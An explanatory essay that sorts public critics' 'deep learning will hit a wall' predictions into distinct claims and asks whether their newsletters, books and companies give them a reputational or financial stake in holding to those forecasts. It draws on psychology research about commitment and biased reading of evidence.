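# Professional critics of deep learning and their reputational stake in predicting a wall

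## The critics and what they predicted

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, so that they learn from examples rather than written rules. The method took off in 2012, and critics began to ask that same year how far it could go. Some later predicted that it would soon stop producing important progress, or "hit a wall," and a few have become known for that prediction through books, newsletters, talks and companies. Those few have something to lose by dropping the forecast. The critics' forecasts differed, so it is hard to judge whether this stake affects how they read new evidence without first knowing what each of them predicted.

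### Deep learning, language models and scaling

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses handwritten digits as an example in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). The image enters at a layer of input units and passes through "hidden" layers, and the network outputs a label such as 2 or 3. A procedure called back-propagation adjusts the connections, example by example, until a given input tends to produce the right output. The network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million parameters, or adjustable connection strengths. It learned from roughly a million labeled examples to sort photographs into about a thousand categories.

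A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it an enormous amount of writing. They usually then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport attributes the leaps made by OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 to larger networks and more pretraining text. He reports that companies kept enlarging their models after GPT-4 but saw smaller gains.

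Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters. Much of the industry's confidence in it goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They measured a model's loss, roughly its error in predicting the next piece of text, and found that it fell along a smooth curve as models grew. For a model with N parameters, and with enough data and computation, the curve is approximately

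L(N) = (C / N)^0.076

where C is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by about 0.84, a cut of 16%. The next cut of 16% takes another tenfold increase. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law itself, and a critic who points to them has not yet shown that the law is failing. The formula is also silent on which abilities a model gains as its loss falls, and much of the quarrel between critics and developers concerns that gap.

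Pure scaling is the narrower practice of relying on larger pretraining runs alone. It excludes training for reasoning, tool use, and test-time compute, in which a model uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering.

### Four claims behind one word

People use "wall" for at least four different predictions.

The capability claim is that AI systems have stopped improving or soon will. It is the boldest of the four and the easiest to test, because any large gain after the forecast, by any method, counts against it.

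The scaling claim is that pure scaling will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth and flexibility of a human mind. The claim allows for a great deal of progress, and it would still be true if a laboratory built AGI by adding new methods to large models. Only AGI built through bigger pretraining runs alone would refute it.

The reliability claim is that certain errors will persist, above all hallucination, or confidently stating falsehoods. The claim needs an error rate to be testable, because a model that makes up one answer in five and a model that makes up one in a thousand both hallucinate, but a doctor or lawyer would treat them very differently.

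The business claim is that AI companies will not earn back what investors have put into them. This can be true even if the technology thrives. *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, an April 2026 critique of the writer Ed Zitron in the magazine The Argument, makes the comparison with the dot-com boom. Pets.com failed even though the internet became even bigger than its promoters had imagined.

A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so each statement needs its own reading.

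### Marcus from 2012 to 2022

Marcus, now professor emeritus at New York University, did more than anyone to attach the word "wall" to deep learning. He was already criticizing the field in November 2012, when he wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines." He noted that it had no way of representing causes and no obvious way of drawing logical inferences. He did not predict in that article that progress would stop.

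Marcus raised the possibility of a wall in January 2018, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He titled the first section "Is deep learning approaching a wall?" and answered that it "may well be." He then set out ten limits, nine of them under headings that include the words "thus far."

Most of the ten stem from one problem, which Marcus illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, a rule people grasp at once. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training. The networks handled some even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd number, returning 14 for 15, for example. In binary, all even numbers end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1. Marcus concluded that neural networks interpolate well between examples they have seen but extrapolate badly beyond them, and he argued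 that modern networks still had this weakness. His evidence included a study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence into reading-comprehension passages. Average accuracy across sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

From this he firmly concluded that reaching AGI would take other tools alongside deep learning, in particular the explicit symbols and rules of older AI, a combination now called neurosymbolic AI. That conclusion is an early form of the scaling claim. His claims about reliability and business were much looser. He wrote that the answers of deep learning systems "often cannot be fully trusted," describing the systems of the time. He also warned that executives investing heavily "may turn out to be disappointed," and that a failure of driverless cars could bring on another "AI winter," a collapse in funding and interest like that of the 1970s.

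Marcus's paper gave no date for the wall and no measurement by which a reader would recognize it. He thought deep learning was unlikely to disappear and should not, but he took no position on whether it would persist, change into something new or be replaced. He wrote before the rise of LLMs, when deep learning mostly meant sorting labeled examples into categories. He considered systems that learn without human labels, for instance by predicting the next frame of a video, and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference." Language models learn in a closely related way, by predicting the next word, and they have since advanced a long way on open-ended inference. His remark about how much data deep learning needs has held up better.

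In January 2018, a hedged prediction that deep learning would hit a wall was a respectable opinion. Marcus opened his paper with a remark about diminishing returns that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had made a few weeks earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, one of deep learning's founders, had told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation. Han (2018) reported in *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* that Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most closely associated with the method, had agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017 that research was no longer advancing rapidly.

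The paper still drew criticism of Marcus, and that December, after a long argument with LeCun on Twitter, he restated his position in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, in the magazine Nautilus (2018). He called deep learning "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems" but "not a panacea." He objected to the idea that it might reach general intelligence by itself, given a little more time and data, a claim about scaling that did not name any specific capability deep learning would lack.

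On March 10, 2022, Marcus returned to the idea of a wall in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, also in Nautilus. The title is unhedged, but Marcus hedged several times in the body, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns."

The 2018 paper dealt mainly with networks that classify, but the field had since changed, and the essay took on the argument from scaling laws. Marcus objected that Kaplan's team had measured how well models predict words, which is not the same as measuring comprehension. He added that the laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He cited early results from DeepMind and others, who had found that models larger than GPT-3 improved less on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and from Google researchers, who had found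 that larger models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. He also reported that GPT-3, asked to continue a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, wrote that the drinker died.

Marcus again recommended combining neural networks with symbols, and he counted two of DeepMind's successes, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold2, as such hybrids. This narrows his prediction, because a later success that combined a network with search or explicit rules would not contradict the essay.

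Marcus again set no date, model size or test score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that within a few years computers would think, read legal documents and give medical advice. Marcus replied, "Maybe, but maybe not." He also made his business claim conditional, writing that if scaling failed to deliver safe driverless cars, tens of billions of dollars "could turn out to be for naught."

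Someone who saw only the title would have come away with the capability claim, though the essay mostly makes the scaling claim. Marcus himself has complained about this. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that the essay was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough, and that he would slightly soften the title. The text largely supports him, except in the passage on scaling limits. That passage cautiously suggested that larger models were faltering on reasoning and common sense, which are capabilities.

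By February 2025 he was making three of the four claims in a single column. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that pure scaling "has not worked," that hallucinations still plagued the newest systems, and that many AI companies "will probably never make back their investments." He did not say that capabilities had stopped improving, and he allowed that test-time compute would help for a while on at least some kinds of problems. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he connected the reliability claim to the business claim by arguing that hallucinations limit what the technology can earn if no one can eliminate them.

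### The other critics

Ed Zitron, who works in public relations and writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, made the plainest claim about capabilities. In March 2024 he asked whether AI had peaked. On July 8, in *Pop Culture* (2024), he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked," and could do little beyond what it was already doing except faster and with some new inputs. He gave partly technical reasons, arguing that the models produce likely continuations without understanding them, that the supply of training text was running short, and that each further improvement required exponentially more data and therefore money. Later that month, in *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, he wrote that he saw "no signs" that the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, could do significantly more. He allowed for one possible exception, a reasoning system that OpenAI was reportedly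 developing under the name Strawberry. He granted that success would be a huge achievement but called it "very, very unlikely."

Zitron made the business claim in the same two essays, where he saw "no path to profitability" and thought that OpenAI might be close to collapse. He has continued to make both the business and capability claims. The programmer Dan Luu's 2026 review, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, quotes him as saying in January of that year that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago," but adds that Zitron conceded limited improvement later in the year. In *AI Is Getting Way Too Expensive*, also from 2026, Zitron called LLMs "a definitively niche technology." The Argument grants that a bubble looked plausible in 2024 but rejects the capability claim. It argues that progress from 2024 to 2026 was much faster than in the two years before, and that the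 price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen to about a thousandth of its level at GPT-4's release.

Chollet's 2017 remark was a narrow capability claim. He wrote that "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017" for problems where deep learning had already brought transformative gains, such as vision and speech. He said nothing there about language or reasoning. By mid-2024, as Zitron reported, Chollet was arguing that LLMs cannot lead to AGI. This is close to the scaling claim but broader, because it applies to LLMs however developers train them.

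LeCun doesn't fit easily among the critics who predicted a wall, because he ridiculed the idea. Then chief AI scientist at Meta, he replied to Marcus's 2022 essay that "not only is AI not 'hitting a wall'", but cars with AI driving assistance were not hitting walls either. In June of that year he published a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, in which he argued that scaling up existing models would not be enough for human-level AI. He proposed a different design, also a form of deep learning, that learns a model of the world. He therefore rejected the capability claim and made the scaling claim within a few months, without contradicting himself.

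Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, was unusual in giving years for his predictions. In a list dated January 1, 2018, he expected the popular press to be running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond it to emerge no earlier than 2023 and no later than 2027. The first prediction is about press coverage, while the second is closer to the scaling claim because it assumes that the field will want a successor to deep learning. However, it does not require deep learning to stop improving in the meantime.

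Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a narrower argument about planning. In a February 2024 paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues argued that standard language models cannot produce reliable plans or check their own work without outside help. They recommended pairing the model with an external program that verifies each plan.

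Melanie Mitchell and Emily Bender criticized AI without predicting a wall. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* in April 2021. She asked why researchers keep overestimating how close they are to human-level AI, and named several fallacies, including the belief that success on a narrow task is a first step on a continuous path to general intelligence.

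Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper of March 2021 with Timnit Gebru and others. They described language models as stitching together word sequences without reference to meaning, and objected to the environmental cost of ever larger models and to the biases in their training text. Most of these objections would carry as much weight, or more, if the models kept getting better, though the description can be read as implying a lasting limit on understanding. In 2022, Nautilus quoted Bender's complaint that overpromising about such models tends to "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. That complaint is about hype and funding, and doesn't depend on the models reaching a limit either.

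The table sorts the statements by claim. It covers only what each person said on the date given.

| Critic | Date | Statement in brief | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | January 2018 | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and needs other methods to reach AGI | Scaling; capability, hedged |
| Marcus | March 2022 | Scaling may be near its limits; hybrids are the better route | Scaling; reliability; capability, hedged in the text but not in the title |
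| Marcus | February 2025 | Pure scaling has failed, errors persist, many firms will not recover their money | Scaling; reliability; business |
| Zitron | July 2024 | Generative AI is at or past its peak and has no path to profit | Capability; business |
| Chollet | December 2017 | Diminishing returns in fields such as vision and speech | Capability, in those fields only |
| LeCun | June 2022 | Scaling existing models is not enough for human-level AI | Scaling; rejected the capability claim the same year |
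| Brooks | January 2018 | A successor to deep learning will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | Closest to scaling |
| Kambhampati | February 2024 | LLMs cannot plan reliably without an outside checker | Reliability, for planning |
| Mitchell | April 2021 | Researchers repeatedly underestimate how hard AI is | No wall |
| Bender | March 2021 | Large models carry social and environmental costs and do not grasp meaning | No wall |

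### AI in December 2026

Zitron's July 2024 version of the capability claim was wrong. Humanity's Last Exam tests AI models on expert-level questions across many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score they reported on the full set was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model had access to tools, so its score is evidence of what AI systems can do but tells us little about pure scaling. That same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents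 had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Performance on ordinary professional work is patchier. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

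## How a prediction becomes a livelihood

Someone who has built an audience on a forecast has more to lose by dropping it than someone who made it in passing. The stake usually grows in steps. An essay draws attention, the attention brings invitations, book contracts and subscribers, and the people who came for the forecast expect to keep hearing it. Marcus and Zitron have both written enough about their careers to show that they took these steps in different orders. The order matters because income cannot explain why a person adopted a belief years before it earned him money, though it might help explain why he keeps it.

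### Marcus's views came before his newsletter

Marcus trained as a cognitive scientist and began criticizing neural networks in research on how people learn language and rules. His 1997 experiment with even and odd numbers contributed to his 2001 academic book, *The Algebraic Mind*. The book argues that people reason with variables, which lets them apply a rule learned from some numbers or words to any others, and that the neural networks then popular could not reliably do the same. In *CONFIRMED*, a newsletter post from November 2024, Marcus traces his warnings back to the book and says he first described hallucinations there. Few companies were selling neural networks in 2001, and a monograph about their limits was not an obvious way to make money.

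In 2014 Marcus co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that tried to make machines learn from less data. Uber bought it in 2016. In 2019 he and Brooks were among the founders of Robust.AI, which aimed to give robots some common sense. That same year he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the case to general readers in *Rebooting AI*. So well before his 2022 essay, Marcus had a reputation, and at times a financial interest, that depended partly on deep learning being insufficient by itself.

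The essay brought Marcus far more attention, much of it hostile. In his 2025 column for Fortune, he recalled that Altman had posted, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Greg Brockman of OpenAI mocked the title, and Elon Musk was still sharing a meme about the idea in June 2024. The phrase spread so far that the journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter used it without realizing that Marcus had coined it, and later added a note crediting him.

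Marcus started his newsletter, Marcus on AI, in May 2022, two months after the essay appeared. Mind Matters quotes him in *Flash!* as saying he founded it on the notion that "LLM scaling would not bring us to AGI." Invitations and commissions followed. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists seven articles he wrote or co-wrote between June 2022 and May 2026. In May 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Altman. In a post reproduced in Reletter's *Marcus on AI*, he recalls that Senator John Kennedy asked for his three most important suggestions for AI legislation, and that his first was a safety check before release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. His next book, *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), also dealt with policy. In October 2026 he met Pope Leo XIV and reported the meeting in *Marcus on AI* the next day.

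The essay was only part of the reason for this. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people with long-standing views on language models were suddenly in demand. The senators also wanted advice about regulation, and Marcus could have given the same advice even if he had expected rapid progress.

Still, the forecast has become part of how Marcus introduces himself. A commenter in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes his Twitter profile as "Warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out," which is firmer than the essay's hedged wording. He ended another post, *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, by telling readers that he "warned you about the challenges to scaling years before anyone else did" and inviting them to join more than 90,000 other subscribers. When a writer presents his foresight as the reason to subscribe, admitting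 that part of the forecast was wrong gives readers less reason to do so.

Marcus says the newsletter has over 123,000 subscribers. He does not charge people to read it. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, from February 2025, he calls it "reader-supported" and invites people to take a free or paid subscription. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists only free issues, and one reader thanked him for letting people read and comment without a paywall. Paying subscribers are therefore presumably paying mainly to support him rather than for access, and some of them might stop if he changed sides.

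### Zitron's audience came before his forecast

Zitron was already making a living when he began writing about AI. He had been a games journalist, and according to Wikipedia's *Ed Zitron* he founded his public relations firm, EZPR, in 2013 and began his newsletter in 2020. In February 2023 he published *The Rot Economy*, an essay about technology companies that make their products worse in pursuit of growth. He told Walt Hickey in *Ed Zitron on the Rot Economy* that Cool Zone Media, a podcast company within iHeartRadio, approached him late in 2023 about a weekly show because his newsletter had the kind of voice its staff had been discussing.

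By the end of 2023, Zitron had signed the contract for the podcast that became *Better Offline*, a few months before he first asked in print whether AI had peaked. His broader attack on the technology industry won him the podcast. Marcus's career went in nearly the opposite order, since he held his technical view for two decades before it had much of an audience.

In *Thank You*, a post from the end of 2024, Zitron describes how his newsletter grew that year. He began the year with 22,000 subscribers, feeling "kind of lost" and not yet confident about covering the largest technology companies, and he had never written financial analysis. By December he had published long pieces on OpenAI's finances, more than doubled his subscribers, and sold a book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, to Penguin Random House. He credits the newsletter directly for his podcast.

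Ed Zitron's audience kept growing in 2025, when he also began charging for part of his work. In *2025 a retrospective* he counts over 110 podcast episodes and at least 50 interviews, including appearances on the BBC and NPR. He writes that his essay *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* "elevated me in a way that I never expected." *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025) quotes a Wired report that the podcast had reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows. The Financial Times also profiled him, though iHeartRadio would not give the paper his listener numbers (Roush, *The tech blogger who doesn't hold back*). By January 2026 The Guardian was calling him "something of a cult figure" and no longer quite an outsider (Rose, *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*).

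| Date | Newsletter subscribers, by Zitron's count | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 22,000 | Signs the podcast contract |
| End of 2024 | 49,250 (he later gave about 47,000) | First year of the podcast; sells a book |
| End of 2025 | About 88,500 | Starts a paid edition; gives at least 50 interviews |
| November 2026 | 105,000 | Book due in 2027 |

The last figure comes from *About Where's Your Ed At*, where Zitron tells potential advertisers that he does not need them. It is well short of the 150,000 he had hoped to reach by the end of 2026. Readers may have tired of the message, but the whole newsletter business was also slowing. *Was 2026 'peak newsletter'?*, by the technology journalist Casey Newton, cites a Wall Street Journal report that revenue growth had weakened at Substack, the largest newsletter company, and that open rates were falling across the industry.

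The paid edition of *Ed Zitron's Where's Your Ed At* costs $7 a month or $70 a year, so every thousand annual subscribers bring in $70,000 a year before fees. In the summer of 2026, Zitron was sending subscribers a premium article almost every week, and most of his free articles opened with a pitch for the paid edition. His titles include *The AI Hater's Manifesto* and *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?*, so people who subscribe have a fairly clear idea of what they will get. Marcus's readers can also guess his general view, but they don't pay to read it.

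Zitron also runs a public relations firm, EZPR, and some of its clients are AI companies. In his Wired profile, *THE MANY SIDES OF Ed Zitron*, Craggs (2026) asked whether the attacks on the industry had cost the firm any business. Zitron said no, although one client had thought him a little mean to Altman. He added that, because he has to make more than he spends, he is offended when people celebrate companies that lose billions. Longreads (2025) reproduces a passage in which Craggs calls the arrangement a contradiction that Zitron "doesn't hide but which he rarely discusses."

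His newsletter and his firm, EZPR, give him conflicting incentives, so any explanation of his views based on his income needs to specify which source. A collapse of the AI industry would vindicate the newsletter but could hurt some of the firm's clients. EZPR also gives him income to fall back on if his readers leave, so he depends less on his forecast than his output suggests.

### The other critics' books and companies

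Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, and in 2025 published *The AI Con*, a book for general readers. They treat "AI" largely as a marketing term that companies use to justify replacing workers and taking other people's data. The book's title would make it awkward for them to soften their position. But the book accuses companies of hype and does not depend on deep learning hitting a wall, so a higher test score hurts their credibility less than it hurts Zitron's. They would have more trouble with good evidence that the products do valuable work for their users.

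LeCun and Chollet have a more direct financial stake, because both founded companies that pursue other technical approaches. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is building the kind of world model he proposed in his 2022 position paper. Chollet left Google in late 2024 and founded Ndea with Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop. Ndea works on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces a few given examples. A neural network guides the search, because there are too many possible programs to try them all.

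If bigger language models led to AGI, investors would have much less reason to back either company. Both founders therefore have a financial stake in something close to the claim that scaling won't be enough, while a columnist mainly risks losing readers and reputation. But a founder also has to build something that works, and misjudging a rival method could ruin the company. That gives founders a good reason to follow the rival's results closely, which a newsletter writer doesn't have.

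Both men held their beliefs several years before their companies existed. Chollet set out his view of intelligence in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and LeCun published his proposal while working for a company that was spending heavily on language models. Chollet had also publicly revised part of his view of the newest models before he announced Ndea in January 2025, so someone invested in an alternative can still change their mind.

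### What an audience rewards

Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski on how a stance can become a career. He thinks the surest way to gain a following is to take positions that "leave no room for doubt," because nobody gets many podcast or television appearances by saying that a market could go either way. A provocative stance brings attention and approval, which encourage a more provocative one, and the writer gradually radicalizes himself. Eventually the stance becomes "an identity, a personal brand" rather than an opinion he could change. Zalewski names Zitron's newsletter as an example and says that a more nuanced writer gets either no reaction or scorn from both sides.

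This account combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that audiences pick out the most certain people among those with views on AI, which could happen without any writer changing his mind. The second is that approval pushes a writer further than he would otherwise have gone. Only the second would mean that an audience affects a critic's judgment.

Selection has plenty of support. Luu largely accepts it and reports watching many people turn into caricatures of themselves as they pursued engagement. The technologist Anil Dash, who agrees with the substance of nearly every common critique of AI, complained that critics had turned these critiques into "a competition about who can frame them in the most scathing way online" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

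Evidence of change is thinner, though Zitron supplies some himself. In *Thank You* he writes that whenever he worries he has gone too hard or been too emotional, an "outpouring of support" surprises him. He feared he had overdone one essay, but readers told him they shared the feelings in it, and he then wrote another that he calls "the hardest I've gone." This is a small example of the loop that Zalewski describes, but it concerns tone, and a writer can get angrier without reading the evidence differently. Zitron also says that his editor talks him through the logic of an argument when he is tempted to retreat from it.

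The timing is a problem for the theory in Marcus's case. He gave the 2022 essay its unhedged title before he had a newsletter, so subscribers cannot have pushed him into it, though they could have made it harder to take back.

Newsletter writers who don't cover AI have also described pressure from readers. Substack, which hosts Marcus's newsletter, says in *4 million* that "Creators can only make money when their subscribers are happy." The essayist Freddie deBoer reports in *My Approach to Subscriber Perks* that a decent number of people told him they had unsubscribed after a couple of very unpopular posts. He couldn't tell how much of the dip in subscriptions the posts had caused, because many annual subscriptions were expiring at the same time. In *Why this is not a paid newsletter*, the writer of Programmable Mutter explains that not charging "lowers the stakes and the pressure." If so,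 Zitron, who charges, should feel more pressure than Marcus, who asks for support. But none of these accounts measures how many readers either man would lose by changing his mind, and a well-known skeptic who publicly changed position might even gain some.

An audience can also filter what reaches a writer. Luu relays complaints from Reddit users that moderators of Zitron's forum ban people who post signs that AI has improved. The complaints come from people who dislike the forum, and they do not establish what Zitron himself reads. If they are accurate, though, he is unlikely to hear much contrary evidence from his most devoted followers.

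Luu also offers counterexamples to the idea that writers need extreme positions to succeed. Luu's own blog, which mostly avoids them, had 610,000 unique visitors in a month, though an unknown share were bots. Simon Willison writes about AI in a style that Luu calls the opposite of clickbait, and sponsors support him as a full-time open-source developer. Luu suspects that Willison has more readers than Zitron among programmers and other serious users of AI. Zitron appeals to a different public. Craggs writes, in the passage on Longreads, that Zitron holds out "the seductive promise of some great comeuppance" to people who see little justice elsewhere. Zitron answered "I feel it in my soul" when he was asked on the radio program *On the Media* how he could be so sure of a collapse.

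### Ridicule and lost jobs

Critics have also suffered for their positions, which makes it harder to see them as having found an easy market. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper. She says the company fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Marcus writes in *CONFIRMED* that he got "endless grief" for the 2022 essay and alleges that LeCun and many others "tried to deplatform me." Mind Matters' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering "phony comfort"* reports that he described 2022 and 2023 as dark years in which people "constantly ridiculed" him, and that he kept going because he knew the truth would come out.

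Optimism about AI has usually paid better than criticism. In *A very very brief history of AI so far*, slides for a 2023 seminar at the International Monetary Fund, Marcus joked about the field's early overconfidence "that hubris was good, because it raised a ton of money." He complains in *CONFIRMED* that journalists have mostly listened to people with vested interests in AI. This is a fair point about the industry's incentives, but Marcus's own, smaller stake may still affect his judgment, since people can be unwilling to give up a view even when it pays poorly.

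Ridicule may make a position harder to leave. Marcus published *Five ways in which the last 3 months* on his birthday and ended it with "there is no sweeter gift than vindication." Someone who has waited three years for famous opponents to admit they were wrong would find it especially unpleasant to concede to them.

But Marcus has not ruled out being wrong. When Newton accused AI skeptics of selling comfort, Marcus replied in *Hard-forked!* that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it." He argued that even a 5% chance that he was mistaken was reason enough to prepare for more dangerous AI. One participant in the LessWrong discussion writes that Marcus is willing to admit a mistake when someone points it out without attacking him. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that mockery may have done more than his subscribers to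 make it hard for him to back down.

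## Why a public commitment could bias a reader of evidence

Subscribers, ridicule and a well-known slogan can all make it hard for a critic to back down. Psychologists and economists have spent about seventy years studying whether such pressures also change how people read new results. Their subjects have included students, business managers, political forecasters and one flying-saucer group. They have not tested AI critics, so their findings suggest which biases to look for but cannot show whether a particular critic has them.

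### Judging unwelcome evidence

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper published a well-known experiment on how people judge evidence against their own side. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favor and half opposed. Each student read about two invented studies on whether executions deter murder. One found that they do, and the other found more murders where the death penalty was in force. The students read a description of each study's methods, some criticisms and the authors' replies, then rated the study on a scale from −8 to 8.

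*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports the results of an experiment by Lord and colleagues, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies on whether it deters crime. Supporters rated how well the research was done at an average of 1.5 for the study that found deterrence and −1.6 for the other. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. Supporters also said the reading had moved them 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said 1.7 points further against. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence makes people with opposing views disagree more.

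Guess and Coppock reject that conclusion. They repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people and found the same lopsided ratings. But the original had no comparison group, so they also assigned people at random to read different amounts of evidence for each side. Both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they read. Among participants with the most extreme initial attitudes, each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and each study in favor raised it by 0.15, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that mixed evidence makes some people's views more extreme, but infrequently.

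People can therefore call a study poor and still move toward its conclusion, so we can learn little from a critic's harsh review of a benchmark about whether the result shifted the critic's view. Some extra suspicion is also reasonable. A physicist who reads that a particle has travelled faster than light should suspect the equipment first, because the evidence for the speed limit is so strong. The experiment cannot distinguish such suspicion from unwillingness to be wrong.

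Opponents who had seen only the headline result in favor of deterrence said it had moved them 0.4 points toward the death penalty. After reading the methods and criticisms, they said the same study had moved them 0.9 points away. People are poor judges of how much they have changed, so the exact figures mean little, but the criticisms seem to have given the students a reason to dismiss the result, which may explain their harsh ratings. AI results nearly always come with details that could be used the same way, such as whether test questions leaked into the training data or whether the model had tools.

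### Responsibility for an earlier choice

The Stanford students held opinions, but they had not published them or made decisions based on them. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw tested the effect of having made a decision. He asked 240 business students to play an executive who splits research money between two divisions of a company. Half chose which division would get the first $10 million, while the rest learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them that the chosen division had since done well or badly and asked them to split another $20 million.

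Students who had made a choice that turned out badly gave the same division $13.1 million on average, compared with $8.4 million to $9.4 million in the other three groups. Only the people responsible for the original decision gave extra money after bad results, a pattern now called escalation of commitment.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two later attempts to repeat the finding. Białek and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2021, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt got mixed results in 2022. The experiment also measured spending rather than belief. A student might give a struggling division more money because it needs it, without thinking any better of its prospects. Likewise, a critic who writes another essay on the same theme after a failed forecast has put in more effort, but may privately be less confident than before.

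### The flying-saucer group

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, provides dramatic evidence that committed people resist contrary facts. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, her most committed followers decided that their goodness had averted the flood, and they began eagerly seeking converts, though they had previously shunned publicity. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Someone who has given up a job and a good name for a belief would find it painful to admit that the belief was false, and winning converts makes the belief easier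 to keep.

Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and rejected nearly all of this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*. The group had been recruiting for months before the deadline. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had published the prophecy in a magazine in September, and on December 18 Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing." In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. She kept teaching for decades, but the 24 volumes of her teachings that her followers later compiled neither describe nor defend the prediction.

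The researchers also shaped what they observed. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain their absence, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his supposed doubts. Laughead told him "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken had prompted this clear statement of commitment. Martin wrote the message about the canceled flood only after Riecken came back and announced that his faith was restored.

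Kelly also shows that the researchers interpreted similar events differently depending on the date. When a salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, Martin and a friend explained the prophecy to him for over an hour, and the book treats this as part of a period with little recruiting. When an Air Force sergeant visited on December 18 and listened to Martin for an hour and a half, the book presents it as an example of vigorous recruiting. The researchers had a theory to defend, and this inconsistency may be the episode's best evidence that commitment affects how people read events.

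Kelly grants that some followers kept up the belief for several days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. The couple and Martin continued to believe in messages from aliens, and they seem to have dropped the prediction but kept the worldview behind it. Other researchers who followed religious groups after failed prophecies, beginning with Hardyck and Braden in 1962, generally found no burst of recruiting either. So there is little reason to expect a critic to become louder after a contrary result. The critic may stop mentioning the forecast but keep the general outlook, which is harder for readers to notice.

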